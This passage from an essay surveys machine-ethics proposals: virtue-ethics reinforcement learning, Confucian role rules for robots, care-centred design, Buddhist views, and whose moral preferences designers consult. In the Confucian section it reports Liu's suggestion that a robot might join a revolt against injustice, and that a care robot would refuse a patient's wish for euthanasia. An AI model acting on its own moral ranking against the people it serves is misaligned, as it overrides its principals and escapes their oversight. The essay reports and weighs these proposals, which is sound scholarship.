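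A few mixed systems did include virtue ethics. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia modelled both Aristotle's and Kant's ethics in logic. A later design for driverless cars used virtue ethics to give different vehicles different goals, so that breaking a traffic rule counted less heavily against an ambulance than against a taxi.

Drawing on virtue ethics, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* that nobody can write a rule for every situation, but a virtuous person keeps learning from experience. In their account, such a person does the right thing for the right reasons and looks for what Aristotle called the golden mean, such as bravery, which lies between cowardice and recklessness.

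Suppose two nurses stop bringing up a treatment that a patient has refused. One respects the patient's decision and the other is tired of arguing. They act the same way today, but if the patient begins to have doubts tomorrow, the first nurse is more likely to notice. Character therefore matters even to someone who cares only about actions, because it affects the next action. The Andersons could reply that the machine should be tested on more cases, but testing only covers cases somebody has thought of. Their position was also less purely about actions than their argument suggests, since they wanted a machine to be able to justify what it did by citing a principle.

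Vishwanath and colleagues proposed using role-playing games to train virtuous machines by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. In one such game, *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer who earns a salary by judging documents correctly and may be tempted to bend the rules out of kindness or for a bribe. Maximising salary alone would give a program little incentive to act kindly. They therefore suggested keeping the reward but changing the overall objective to also steer the program towards a preferred pattern of behaviour.

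In the medicine case, a simple version might look like this. Let q be the share of refusals after which an adviser tries again. The hospital rewards persuasion, but the designers think a considerate adviser would try again after one refusal in five. The program maximises:

Score = 10q − w(q − 0.2)²

The number w sets how strongly the designers penalise departures from their ideal. The score is highest when q = 0.2 + 5/w. With w at 50, the adviser tries again after 30 per cent of refusals, and with w at 10, after 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any such scheme needs somebody to supply them. Even if the machine learns its habits from experience, the designers choose the golden mean it aims for.

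Vishwanath and colleagues wanted a machine that "behaves as morally well as we do in a context". They accepted that being nice and fair takes different forms in different societies, so the standard for the machine depends heavily on who "we" are.

### A robot that keeps to its role

Confucian proposals appeared shortly after the early period. In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) wrote that people are born into relationships that carry duties. In their view, a father learns to be a good father through his dealings with his daughter, not from books. They wanted designers to ask what role a robot will have, what traits would make it good in that role, and how dealing with it every day will shape its user's character.

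The philosopher JeeLoo Liu had already turned some of these ideas into rules for robots. Her first rule is that a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. Her second is that, if it has another option, it must not do what people would find most displeasing. Zhu and colleagues quote a further rule from 2017, that the robot must help people become morally better, as long as this does not break the first two rules, and must refuse to help with immoral projects.

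The first rule changes some verdicts. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu (2023) wrote that a driverless car should not sacrifice its driver to save a school bus, because its role is to drive that person safely. A utilitarian car would probably do the opposite. Liu also wrote that a care robot should not judge whether a patient's life is worth keeping, or help with euthanasia, even if the patient wants it. Liu's reason was partly caution, since machines may become very powerful and a machine confined to one job can do less damage.

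If a patient refuses treatment, a robot whose role is to deliver tablets might leave any persuasion to the staff, while a robot nurse might have to try again. So what the robot should do depends on who assigns its role, which in practice would be the manufacturer or the hospital. Murphy and Woods's law about roles had also not specified who assigns them.

Role ethics could also change what a machine records. MedEthEx had no entry for the patient's daughter. A designer who thought that family relationships carry duties might record what the daughter and her mother owe each other. The patient might welcome this, or she might find that it gave her family another way to pressure her.

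Liu's second rule requires a ranking of what people find most displeasing. Liu suggested that radical injustice might rank as worse than physical harm, in which case a robot could conceivably join a revolt against injustice. If another designer ranked physical harm as worse, the robot would stay out. Zhu and colleagues report that scholars have read Confucian ethics as a theory of duty, of virtue and of care, so calling a robot "Confucian" does not settle the ranking. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, Liu asked readers online what robots should do when virtues such as loyalty and humaneness conflict, in cases that included assisted suicide. The survey was a sensible way to test a philosopher's ranking, although people who read about Confucian philosophy may not think as patients do.

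### Care and compassion

Another approach came from within the period. van Wynsberghe (2012), in *Designing Robots for Care*, was concerned with robots that would enter the relationship between a nurse and a patient at a vulnerable time in the patient's life. As Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott explain, her method builds on the ethics of care of the political theorist Joan Tronto. A set of slides on the method, *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, lists what a designer should examine:

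- the context, such as a hospital ward, a nursing home or the patient's own home
- the practice, such as lifting, bathing or feeding
- the people involved
- the type of robot, which may enhance, assist or replace a human carer
- the way four moral elements appear in the practice, namely attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity

The context and the practice can change how a designer interprets and ranks values. A robot that brings tablets to patients on a ward works near nurses who may see that a patient is frightened. If the same robot works in a home where nobody visits, the designer has to ask who will notice the fear, who will be responsible if nobody does, and how the patient can respond to the robot. A designer using van Wynsberghe's method would have reason to distinguish between attempts at persuasion that MedEthEx scored alike.

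Most of this moral work happens before anyone switches the robot on, and the finished robot does not need to use any moral principle in its calculations. Moor might have called it an implicit ethical agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues included only systems that are explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, so care ethics could influence a robot's whole design without the robot being counted in their totals. Care ethics is therefore absent from the table partly because of how researchers defined machine ethics.

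Buddhist writers raised the different question of what people owe to the machine. James Hughes, the executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), wrote a chapter called "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots" for an MIT Press anthology on robot ethics. According to IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015), he thinks it wrong to create self-aware machine minds that exist only to satisfy human needs. A designer who agreed would either keep a care robot from becoming self-aware or give it some purpose of its own. Susan Leigh Anderson had reached a related conclusion about Asimov's Andrew without appealing to Buddhism. Neither argument applies to a program like MedEthEx, which has no awareness. *Empathy, Compassion and Social Robots* is closer to existing machines because it applies a Buddhist idea of empathy to relations between people and social robots, but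 it is presented only as a first step.

### Who was asked?

A designer can use any of these traditions without asking the people a robot will affect. Liu took her virtues from the *Analects* and the Andersons took their duties from a textbook, so patients chose neither list. The older people whom EthEl would remind to take their medication, and report if they refused, had no part in the judgments from which its rule was learned. Civilians near Arkin's robots could influence the laws of war only through their governments.

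In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues describe some later projects that drew on more people. One group designed a robot to mediate between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Experts provided its rules, which covered matters such as yelling and the patient's safety, but Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the system as tested against non-experts. Another group built a military model that weighs harm to civilians against military necessity, proportionality and the prospect of success. They adjusted the weights with a scenario, then surveyed both experts and non-experts about it.

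Both groups went further than the Andersons, who tested their programs only against ethicists. But non-experts are a poor substitute for the people affected. A healthy volunteer can say whether a robot should interrupt an argument without knowing what it is like to depend on the caregiver who is shouting. Someone filling in a survey at home about an air strike has much less at stake than a person living near the target.

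### Would other people have answered differently?

The best evidence that this matters comes from a study of driverless cars by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, which Liu recounts. Participants strongly agreed that it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers if this saved more lives, but they preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. A designer who consulted them only as judges of other people's cars, and not as future passengers, would conclude that the public wanted utilitarian cars, and might then find that few people would buy one. The researchers warned that making such cars compulsory could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of a safer technology.

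A hospital might find something similar. People who are well may think that staff should try hard to persuade anyone who refuses a life-saving drug, but may disagree after a week as patients. A hospital could find out by asking patients, but nobody can infer the answer from a study of cars.

Culture may matter as well as position. Tolmeijer and colleagues cited recent evidence that moral preferences differ between cultures, and thought that people would more readily accept ethical machines that could reflect a society's preferences. They added that researchers still disagree about whether to look instead for a moral grammar that all humans share.

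The Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about driverless cars, can reach people whom no panel of ethicists would include. But its players choose to take part, so they may not resemble the people who will share the road with the cars. The game also covers only unavoidable accidents. Tolmeijer and colleagues noted that runaway trolleys are extremely rare, and that experts and the public largely agree about how to behave in many ordinary situations. People who disagree about whether a car should save the old or the young may agree that it should slow down near a school. Differences between players' answers are therefore a reason to be careful with the rare cases, but weaker evidence that each country needs a completely different machine.

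A good reply to all these complaints about omission is that a moral view is not wrong just because the people who developed it were few or alike. MedEthEx got the principle that a competent adult may refuse treatment from a small circle of ethicists, which does not make the principle any worse. Support from people on every continent would not improve a bad principle either. Adding a tradition can also make a machine worse for some people. A woman who left home to escape her family's expectations may not want a care robot that enforces her duties as a daughter.

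The reply is a better defense of the principles a small group states than of the list of facts the group thinks to record. People with similar training and positions are likely to overlook the same things. EthEl, for instance, had no entry for a patient's reason for refusing a drug. If its designers had asked people who take such drugs whether a machine should report them for refusing, someone would probably have said that it depends on the reason.
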